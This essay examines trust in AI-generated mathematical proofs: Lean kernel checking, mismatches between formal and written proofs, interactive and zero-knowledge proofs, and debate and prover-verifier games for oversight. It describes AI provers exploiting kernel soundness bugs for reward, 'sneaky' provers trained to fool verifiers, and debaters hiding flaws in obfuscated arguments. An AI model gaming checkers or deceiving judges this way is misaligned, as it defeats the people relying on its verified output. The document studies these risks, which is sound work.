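The first line defines a natural number n as even if there is a natural number k with n = 2k. The statement after it is that, given m and n and proofs hm and hn that both are even, m + n is even.

The proof follows the word `by`. One `obtain` line gets a number a with m = 2a from hm, and the other gets a number b with n = 2b from hn. The last line gives a + b as half of m + n, which requires a proof that m + n = 2(a + b). The `rw` command proves this by replacing m with 2a and n with 2b, then multiplying out the brackets with the library rule Nat.mul_add.

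Commands like these are called tactics. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean turns them into a single program, the *proof term*, which is checked by the kernel, a small trusted part of Lean. A program can serve as a proof because logic and programming have matching rules. A proof that A implies B works like a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. A proof that some number has a property is a pair containing the number and a proof that it has the property. So the proof term here is a function that takes two such pairs and returns a third. Given 3 with a proof that 6 = 2 · 3, and 5 with a proof that 10 = 2 · 5, it returns 8 with a proof that 16 = 2 · 8.

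Types in programming languages record what a function accepts and returns, and in Lean the statement of a theorem is the type of its proof. The kernel checks a proof by confirming that the types match at every step. If the last line gave a + b + 1 instead of a + b, the pair would need a proof that m + n = 2(a + b + 1). Nothing in the file provides one, so Lean would reject the proof.

The library rule for brackets has its own proof term, which refers to earlier ones. These references lead back to definitions, the built-in rules of the language and a few axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard axioms and can list every axiom a theorem depends on. It also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for unwritten proofs. In *The Math Is Haunted*, Abramov (2025) calls it a universal proof because it closes any goal. Lean treats `sorry` as an extra axiom, so it appears in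 the list.

### Why the source of the proof does not matter

The kernel receives only a proof term and the definitions and theorems it refers to, so it has no information about who wrote them, how many attempts failed first, or why anyone thought of a + b. A program that tried ten thousand wrong numbers before a + b would pass the same check as a student who saw the answer at once. A network that adds by turning dials has to produce a proof term, just as a person who carries digits does. A theorem with a valid proof is true even if the prover that submitted the proof meant to deceive its users.

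This strongly supports the claim that a system can certify its theorems even if no one follows its reasoning. People have already used formal proof this way on their own work. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the greengrocer's stack of oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to check it by machine, which took from 2003 to 2014.

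In 2020, Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he was not entirely sure of it. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Scholze wanted to convince himself, whereas Hales had wanted to convince the world. A presentation from Lean (2026) reports that Johan Commelin's team verified the proof, with minor corrections, and simplified it "without fully understanding the proof". So the people who write a formal proof may not fully understand it either, but it can still convince an expert who had doubts.

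### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has spent years promoting Lean, responded in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. He thinks that Lean code carries an important signal, but that people need to ask four questions before relying on code that an AI has generated:

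- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The mismatch between a formal statement and the intended theorem can be very small. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement still compiles because it is well-formed, even though it is false.

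Someone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the theorem. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is worse. Suppose the definition of IsEven allowed k to be a fraction. Every number would then be even; 7, for example, is twice 3½. The theorem about sums would still be true and almost the same proof would pass, but we would learn nothing about even numbers from it.

A program cannot fully check whether a formal statement matches an informal question. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that such a check requires a formal version of the question. Someone then has to ask whether that version is right, and so on until a person judges that some formal text means what mathematicians mean. The paper traces the point to the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in the 1980s that no formal proof about a program could establish how a physical computer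 would behave.

For the sum of two even numbers, this judgement takes a few seconds. It was also easy for the Riemann hypothesis. People write and review Mathlib, Lean's main library, and it already contained a one-line statement of the hypothesis when a 17-million-line proof appeared in November 2026. Other statements are much harder to read. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

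He considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If the definitions had left out one of the groups on the list, the classification would have been false and no proof could have passed. But this argument rules out only mistakes that make the statement false. If a definition let in groups that do not belong, the statement would be weaker than the real theorem and easier to prove.

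Sometimes the Lean code doesn't attempt to prove the main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI results that came with code. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary from the paper instead. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

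A Lean file is only text until Lean compiles it into a proof term. It must compile against the version of the library it was written for, since names and lemmas change. Rute (2025), writing in a forum for Lean users, noted that proofs by cranks and AI systems often don't compile. Large proofs can also be hard to compile. When Anthropic sent Buzzard 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the work until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in isolation, since AI-generated code could in principle delete his files.

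Code that compiles may still not prove the theorem it is supposed to prove. A file could define IsEven correctly, introduce a second IsEven under which every number is even, and prove the theorem about the second one. It could also add the theorem, or something that implies it, as an axiom. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Buzzard recommends a tool called comparator for such cases. The tool detects altered definitions by comparing the theorem that the code proves with a separately written statement.

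The last danger is a *soundness bug*, a fault in the kernel that makes it accept an invalid proof. One such bug is enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which exploited a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers have since patched it. The prover's honesty does matter here. An honest mathematician is unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but a program trained to get proofs accepted may well find one, because an exploit earns it the same reward as a proof.

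The usual defence is to run the proof through several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean's kernel has versions in different programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. People can also export the proof term as inert data, so that nothing in the original code can interfere with the check.

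Agreement between separately written checkers is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they can share weaknesses. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), the computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton report that in the summer of 2026 Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers, and that Nanoda, a separately written checker, missed the errors too because it had some of the same weaknesses. But once someone fixes a bug in a checker, mathematicians can rerun it on every old proof, which they cannot do with the judgement of human referees.

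### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

Many formal proofs come with a paper for people to read. The kernel checks only the formal proof, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why its approval does not extend to the written one. When an AI system formalises a written proof, it typically revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. The system uses the written argument as a guide, but nothing in the procedure penalises departures from it.

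In a small demonstration, Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write the flawed argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. That proof establishes the theorem, but someone who wanted to know whether the original argument worked might wrongly conclude that it did.

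Bastounis and colleagues' main case is OpenAI's claimed proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI released both a written paper and Lean code. The researchers took particular estimates from the written paper, asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the Lean version, and then followed both arguments by hand. They describe two mismatches in detail.

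One difference is in a lemma about undoing a derivative. The lemma bounds the solution φ of Nφ = F, where F is a function on a two-dimensional torus and N is differentiation in a fixed direction. According to the paper, bounds on F and its derivatives up to order m + 4 are enough to control φ and its derivatives up to order m. The Lean version requires bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

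The paper's argument breaks F into waves, each with a frequency k, and tracks how large each wave can be:

1. Because F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾.
2. Undoing N multiplies the size by at most a constant times (1 + |k|).
3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)ᵐ.
4. The result is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻³. The number of frequencies at a distance of about r from zero grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r · r⁻³ = 1/r², which is finite.

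The Lean proof uses a fourth power in the last step, where the paper uses a third, so it needs one more derivative. On this reasoning, the paper's stronger bound is fine, and the weaker one was enough for the Lean proof.

The other, deeper mismatch is in a bound on the pressure, which is used to argue that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how fast that difference changes from place to place, because the Lean proof uses a different chain of inequalities. Neither bound obviously follows from the other.

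Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code supports the theorem, but that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and neither mismatch shows that it is. The distinction matters for explanation because people would learn from the paper rather than the code. A certified theorem can come with a false account of why it holds, and the certificate would not reveal the error. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. It describes the code in its repository as formalising the "results presented" in the papers, which need not include every intermediate estimate.

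They also argue that no program could translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Suppose that a text defines n as the smallest number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If there is no such n, r doesn't exist and the remark is about nothing. No program can decide for every such equation whether n exists, even if it could tell whether any given program would ever stop.

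Lean can hide the problem because its library defines the smallest element of an empty set as 0. The equation x + y = n always has a solution, x = n and y = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution. The Lean version still sets n = 0 and r = 1, and the proof compiles.

The example is a good warning about default values. The general theorem is less worrying, because it also applies to human translators, who manage well enough in practice, and because few mathematicians define numbers this way. A careful translator could also write "assuming that such an n exists".

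Practical failures are better evidence. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, using other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and who could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

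Some newer systems try to keep the formal proof close to the written one. *AIProver* (2026) describes a procedure that first turns every lemma of the written proof into a Lean statement, with `sorry` in place of its proof, and then freezes those statements. The system then fills in the proofs, using the earlier lemmas so that the main proof keeps its original structure. The procedure also includes a blind back-translation, in which the system uses only the Lean code to describe in plain English what the theorem asserts. This should catch a change like the one from m + 4 to m + 5, if the judge comparing the lemmas notices it. The argument inside each lemma could still differ from the paper's. As Bastounis and colleagues point out, someone also has to check the back-translation.

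### Whether a check that nobody has followed gives knowledge

Philosophers took up this question long before anyone used Lean, because of the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken's proof in the 1970s relied on a long list of small pieces of map, called configurations. They showed that every map must contain at least one configuration, and used a computer to show that none could occur in a smallest map needing five colours. If any maps needed five colours, one of them would be smallest, so no map does.

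Duede and Davey's *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* gives the number of configurations as 1,834. Other accounts give 1,936 or 1,482, apparently because Appel and Haken kept shortening the list. The paper also simplifies the computer's task, describing it as checking that each configuration could be coloured with four colours. The computer had the harder task of showing that a colouring of the rest of the map could always be turned into a colouring of the whole.

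In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had changed the nature of mathematical knowledge. Nobody could go through the proof and confirm each step, so anyone who believed the theorem was also relying on carefully written programs to give true results. People learn that such programs are reliable from experience, as they learn that a thermometer works. Tymoczko accepted that people knew the theorem was true, but thought they knew it the way scientists know the result of an experiment.

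Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that ordinary proofs would then be experiments too. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof uses a lemma she remembers proving that morning without first testing her memory, and her paper contains no premise about its reliability. Burge concluded that people may rely on resources like memory unless they have a reason for doubt. He thought the same of a computer that carries out reasoning its users understand. Appel and Haken could have said at any moment what their program was doing and why, so they could treat its work as an extension of their own.

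The default has a limit that matters for machine provers. Burge imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A good track record would give people some reason to believe her, but only the kind of reason they have for trusting a weather forecaster. Duede and Davey apply this to an imagined neural network that has learned to tell which graphs can be coloured with four colours and has never made a mistake. If it approved every graph on Appel and Haken's list, that would be strong evidence but not a mathematical justification, because nobody knows what procedure the network follows.

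Duede and Davey's solution is to attach a transparent checker to the opaque system. If the system writes out a proof and a program approves it after checking it as a human would, they think people can know the theorem on purely mathematical grounds. The proof can be too long for anyone to read, because only the checker needs to be transparent. This fits Lean well, since a very patient person could carry out each of its kernel's steps.

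Few mathematicians have read the kernel's code, however, so most rely on the word of those who have. Their position is closer to that of the people who heard about the four-colour theorem from Appel and Haken than to that of Appel and Haken themselves. Burge's default might extend to such testimony, but the default then involves trusting people as well as following rules.

Checking one proof with several kernels resembles repeating a measurement with different instruments, which fits Tymoczko's view. Burge could answer that people also reread proofs they already believe, and nobody calls that an experiment. Since both accept that people know the theorem, their disagreement makes little difference to a mathematician deciding whether to use it.

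Transferability matters more. Kenny Easwaran's *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) asks why mathematicians do not accept certain arguments as proofs even when the chance of error is almost zero. For example, one can test whether a large odd number N is prime by picking smaller numbers at random and doing a quick calculation with each. If N is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible choices will reveal it. The chance that twenty random choices all fail to reveal it is therefore at most 1 in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion, which is probably lower than the chance of an error in many long published proofs.

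However, if an author prints the twenty numbers, the reader can repeat the calculations but cannot tell whether the author picked the numbers at random or searched for twenty that would let N pass the test. Easwaran's explanation is that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable, so that an expert becomes convinced by considering the steps, without having to trust the author.

A Lean proof meets part of this standard. The reader can run it on her own computer with a checker of her choice, and an author gains nothing by hiding failed attempts. But the reader does not consider the steps herself. The proof is transferable among people who trust the checker and have checked the statement themselves. They are in a much better position than someone relying on Burge's genius, and they don't have to trust the company that built the prover.

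### Proof as a social process

In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which rejects the assumption behind this discussion, that a correct derivation makes a theorem trustworthy. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading and criticising its proof, and by generalising the theorem and using it elsewhere. They were objecting to attempts to prove computer programs correct. Those proofs were long and unreadable, so they could not earn the same trust because nobody would put them through that process.

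DeMillo and Lipton returned to the argument in November 2026, after OpenAI released its papers. They argue that producing proofs now takes almost no effort, while human attention is as scarce as ever. They call the release "industrial pollution" and do not consider an unreadable machine proof to be a proof.

They argue in part that formal definitions can be wrong, and illustrate this with Euler's formula. Euler claimed that for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical hole inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had not ruled out such shapes, and mathematicians argued for another century before they settled which solids the theorem was about.

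A defender of formal proof can use this example too. Euler's proof was informal, and mathematicians working informally took a hundred years to repair it. Lean would have required a definition of "solid" at the start, which anyone could then have tested against a picture frame. DeMillo and Lipton's best answer is that someone still has to think of the picture frame. People find such cases by arguing about proofs they can read, and they are less likely to find them when faced with 722 papers at once.

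They also argue that formal checking doesn't remove the need for trust, because the mathematician has to rely on the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system below that. They object to the claim on Lean's home page that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", and the bugs of 2026 support their objection. They warn that one false lemma in a shared library could corrupt everything that depends on it.

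DeMillo and Lipton overstate some of their case. The kernel check removes the need to trust the language model's own reasoning, which they include among the things one must trust. They also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers as a sign that the automated process is fragile, but a sign error caused the three retractions that Buzzard mentions on Xena, and none of those papers had Lean code. Rerunning the library on a corrected kernel would expose a false lemma that got in through a kernel bug, but not a wrong definition, so the definitions are again the weak point.

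Their best argument is that a machine-checked proof nobody can read has limited use, because it conveys only a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and a graduate student cannot learn a technique from it. They add that the bit is less useful than it seems, since mathematicians already prove theorems of the form "if the conjecture is true, then ...", which stay valid whether or not the conjecture is true. That is logically correct, but if the conjecture were false, such a theorem would give no information about the cases people cared about. Learning that one bit can therefore show whether years of work have any application.

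The defenders largely agree with them about explanation. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, after compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Formal proof seems to help understanding most when people are closely involved. Commelin's team simplified Scholze's argument while formalising it, and Scholze described Lean as an assistant in navigating a "thick jungle". In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses AI to formalise his own papers and treats the result as a way to improve his research. In both cases somebody already had ideas to test, so the formal check became part of the social process.

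DeMillo and Lipton end by challenging the AI companies to choose one interesting theorem and send someone to present it at an American Mathematical Society meeting, defend its definitions and answer questions from the floor. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts for talks at its meetings, so acceptance certifies nothing. The presenter would first have to understand the proof, because a Lean file can't answer the audience's questions.

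## Convincing a weaker listener through questions

A presenter can clear up obscure parts of a written proof by answering questions. A listener who chooses her questions at random can also catch a much stronger party in a lie, even about a claim she could never check herself. Computer scientists call such an exchange an *interactive proof*. The stronger party is the prover, and the weaker one is the verifier, who does not need to trust the prover.

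### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Six points joined in a ring and six points joined as two separate triangles both have six lines, with two lines at every point, but they are not isomorphic because only the ring is in one piece. Large graphs may have no such obvious difference, and trying every renaming soon becomes impractical. Six points can be renamed in 720 ways, and 100 points in more than 10¹⁵⁷.

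Suppose a powerful program tells a mathematician that two large graphs, A and B, are not isomorphic. She can test the claim like this:

1. She flips a coin in secret and takes A for heads or B for tails.
2. She renames the points at random and shows the program the result.
3. The program answers "A" or "B".
4. She compares the answer with the coin.

If the graphs are different, a powerful enough program always answers correctly, because the shuffled graph is a renaming of only one of them. If they are isomorphic, any shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from A or B, so it contains no information about the coin. The program can then only guess, however powerful it is, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

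The mathematician doesn't need to know any graph theory for this, or how the program tells the graphs apart. When Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson discussed the problem in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* in 1991, nobody knew a general way to write a short proof that two graphs are not isomorphic. Questioning could therefore convince the mathematician in cases where no known kind of short written proof could.

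However, she can't easily use a record of the 20 rounds to convince others. She could have made it up, so it is not transferable in Easwaran's sense. But anyone with access to the program can repeat the test.

### Catching a lie about a sum

Random questions also work for claims about enormous calculations. The expression x + y − xy equals 0 when x and y are both 0, and 1 when at least one of them is 1. Adding its values over the four combinations of 0 and 1 therefore counts the ways to make "x or y" true, and the total is 3. Suppose the prover claims the total is 4.

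1. The verifier asks for the sum over y = 0 and y = 1, as a formula in x. The honest answer is x + 1, which gives 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, or 3 in all. To defend a total of 4, the prover has to give a different formula, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 7. The prover's formula gives 15 and the honest one gives 8, so the prover now has to defend a false claim about x = 7.
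3. The verifier asks for the expression at x = 7 as a formula in y. The honest answer is 7 − 6y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8. The prover needs 15 and gives, say, 7 + y.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 5, and works out the original expression without help: 7 + 5 − 35 = −23. The prover's formula gives 12, which exposes the lie.

The formulas describe straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once, so in each round at most one value of the random number would have let the prover escape detection. The verifier could have added up the four values itself in this two-variable example, but with 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ values to add, while the exchange takes only 100 rounds. More complicated expressions give curves, which can cross a few more times, so the verifier chooses its random numbers from a larger range.

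Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE. This means that a strong enough prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe to do so.

More precisely, PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory bounded by a polynomial in the length of the question. IP is the class of problems that have a verifier which uses random choices, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

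- *Completeness*: if the answer is yes, some prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- *Soundness*: if the answer is no, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability more than 1/3.

Repeating the exchange makes it arbitrarily unlikely that the verifier accepts a false claim or rejects a true one. Shamir proved that the problems that can be checked through such exchanges (IP) are exactly those that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory (PSPACE). Some of these problems are about proofs themselves. A strong enough prover could in principle convince people that a theorem has no formal proof shorter than a million lines, although nobody could look through all the candidates.

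### Sampling a written proof

The verifier in an interactive proof needs someone to question. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, which several groups of computer scientists completed in 1992, concerns a written text that the verifier can only sample.

Sampling works badly on an ordinary proof. If one line in 1,000 is wrong, a reader who checks ten lines at random has a 1% chance of finding it. By the PCP theorem, a program can rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that makes sampling reliable. In this form, any supposed proof of a false statement has faults almost everywhere, so reading a handful of symbols catches it at least half the time. Twenty such checks reduce the chance of being fooled to about one in a million, the same as in the graph test.

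The precise statement concerns NP, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One such problem is deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length. Every problem in NP has a polynomial-time verifier that flips a number of coins proportional to the logarithm of the question's length and reads a fixed number of bits of the proof, however long the proof is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof, and if the claim is false, it rejects any proposed proof with probability at least 1/2.

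In principle, then, someone could check a proof millions of lines long by reading a few hundred bits of the rewritten version. Those bits would make no mathematical sense to her, because the rewriting spreads each step of the original proof across the whole text.

### Convinced but none the wiser

A reader usually learns more from a proof than that the theorem is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, give the example of a graph with a tour that visits every point once. The obvious way to prove that such a tour exists is to show one, but then the reader also learns the route. They define a *zero-knowledge proof* as one that conveys nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

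Goldreich and colleagues showed that every problem in NP has such a proof, provided that secure encryption exists. The standard example is a graph whose points a prover has coloured with three colours so that joined points always differ. The prover can convince a verifier that the colouring exists without revealing it:

1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, for instance turning every red point blue, and seals the colour of each point in its own envelope.
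2. The verifier chooses one line of the graph and opens the envelopes at its two ends.
3. The verifier checks that the colours are different. Then they start again with a new random swap and new envelopes.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must join two points of the same colour. In a graph with 100 lines, each round has at least a 1% chance of finding such a line, so about 1,375 rounds reduce the chance of being fooled to one in a million. But the verifier sees only two different colours in random order each round, which she could have produced herself by picking two colours at random. Because the colours change every round, she cannot combine what she has seen to reconstruct the colouring. In a real exchange, encryption replaces the envelopes.

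The same procedure works for mathematical proofs. A program can convert the question of whether a theorem has a formal proof of a given length into a graph that has a valid three-colouring exactly when such a proof exists. A system with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could therefore make mathematicians practically certain that it had one without revealing any of the proof's steps. They would have excellent reasons to believe the theorem but no idea why it was true.

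### What the theorems require

IP = PSPACE guarantees only that some prover can answer the verifier's questions, and that prover may need unrealistic computing power. In the method for sums, an honest prover may have to add up 2¹⁰⁰ values to find its first formula. This is less of a problem for a prover that already has a formal proof, because it can carry out the colouring protocol or write out the PCP version with a manageable amount of work. But a Lean kernel can check such a proof directly, so questioning adds little unless the proof is secret or too long for the verifier to read.

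All these methods also need an exact formal claim, and like a proof checker they cannot detect a wrong definition in it.

### Two debaters and a judge

Mathematicians usually argue in ordinary language, where a verifier cannot test a claim by plugging in random numbers. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving the prover an opponent instead. Two AI systems each commit to an answer to the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

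Their example from mathematics is counting primes. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half where her count is wrong. Alice then divides her count for that half in the same way. After a few more rounds she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check some addition and notice that 91 = 7 × 13. About 100 rounds would be enough even for a range up to 10³⁰.

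Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play on both sides, debate lets a fast judge settle any question in PSPACE. A verifier can settle the same class of questions by asking a single prover random questions. They treat their result as an analogy, since a human judge is not an algorithm. In practice, debate depends on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

"AI safety via debate" describes a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to identify handwritten digits from a few pixels. When debaters competed to convince the judge by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This shows that a weak judge can benefit from a contest between stronger parties. However, the debaters could not falsify a pixel, whereas someone arguing about a proof can misstate a lemma.

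### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob beats Alice over 91 because he can find the factor 7. He may lose if he knows that she is wrong but not where. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far beyond any published method. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these two claims is false. But if he could always tell which, he could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range.

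Barnes and Christiano ran debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated argument problem* in *Debate update* (2020). One way to build such an argument is to keep adding plausible smaller claims, each of which would have about a 50% chance of being true if the main answer were wrong. After enough of these, the debater probably has several false claims to build on, without knowing which ones are false.

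The judge cannot reject every long argument that might hide a flaw, because honest arguments can be long too. Checking individual steps rarely helps her tell the two apart, since every step of an honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of an obfuscated one. PCP rewriting solves this problem by spreading errors through the whole text, but it works only for formal proofs. A flaw in an informal proof can go unnoticed for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later.

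Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA argument itself to fool a judge, because the judge might be persuaded that a flaw in the primality test would be much easier to find than a factor. They worry more about arguments that depend on expert concepts. An expert may have a short argument using concepts she trusts from long experience. A layperson who lacks those concepts needs a much longer argument, and the expert may be unable to spot an error in it because its structure differs from her own reasoning.

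The same could happen to a machine that reasons very differently from people. It might be sure that an opponent's conclusion was false but be unable to find the faulty step in an argument written for humans. So even though debate aims only to convince the judge, it can fail if there is no good translation between the machine's concepts and the judge's.

### Putting odds on each step

Researchers have since tried to reduce what the honest debater has to do. The original theory could require an honest debater to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a method that needs only a polynomial number, but debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge.

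*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead lets Bob admit that he does not know where the flaw is. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then chooses one to pursue and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a human can judge. Alice gets one reward based on how well her first answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. Beyond that, she gains only by predicting the direction of his errors, and she gains more for larger errors.

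Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The part Alice chooses is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next level, his estimate will typically be off by about 0.01. So Alice can gain very little from a flaw that neither debater can locate.

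The main theorem shows that an honest Alice can win if she can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is *stable*. It also shows that an honest Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's winnings on average, with effort comparable to hers, whether or not her argument is stable. Because this limit holds only on average, the human judge may still be wrong about a particular question. The bound on Bob's effort also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so that number has to stay small.

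An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. In symbols, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. The drug would lose its majority only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

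Proofs are about as unstable as arguments can be. If a proof has ten parts and an error in any of them ruins it, a small doubt ε about each part can add up to a doubt of 10ε about the conclusion, so ρ is 10. In an argument that splits six times, the number of debates needed to teach a system to be honest grows roughly like ρ⁶. That is 64 if ρ is 2, but a million if ρ is 10, which is no better than letting Bob challenge parts at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend very precisely on each part. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and reserve the new method for fuzzier claims.

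Their own paper illustrates the difficulty. An earlier version defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, and three of the six authors found and fixed it. The acknowledgements thank Lean for rejecting another author's incomplete understanding of the proof.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A system can also learn to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used school word problems with known answers and models from the GPT-4 family, which are now old.

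In *Prover verifier games improve legibility*, OpenAI first trained a model only to get the right answer. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

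The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The prover receives one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that do.
3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the prover's new solutions, and the next round begins.

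One sneaky solution concerned two flatmates sharing the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution reads well except that it gives 1150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It correctly rounds up to whole gallons, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 people for the main human test and collected 15,983 judgements. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before either kind of training, and it got many more problems right. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss known as the *legibility tax*.

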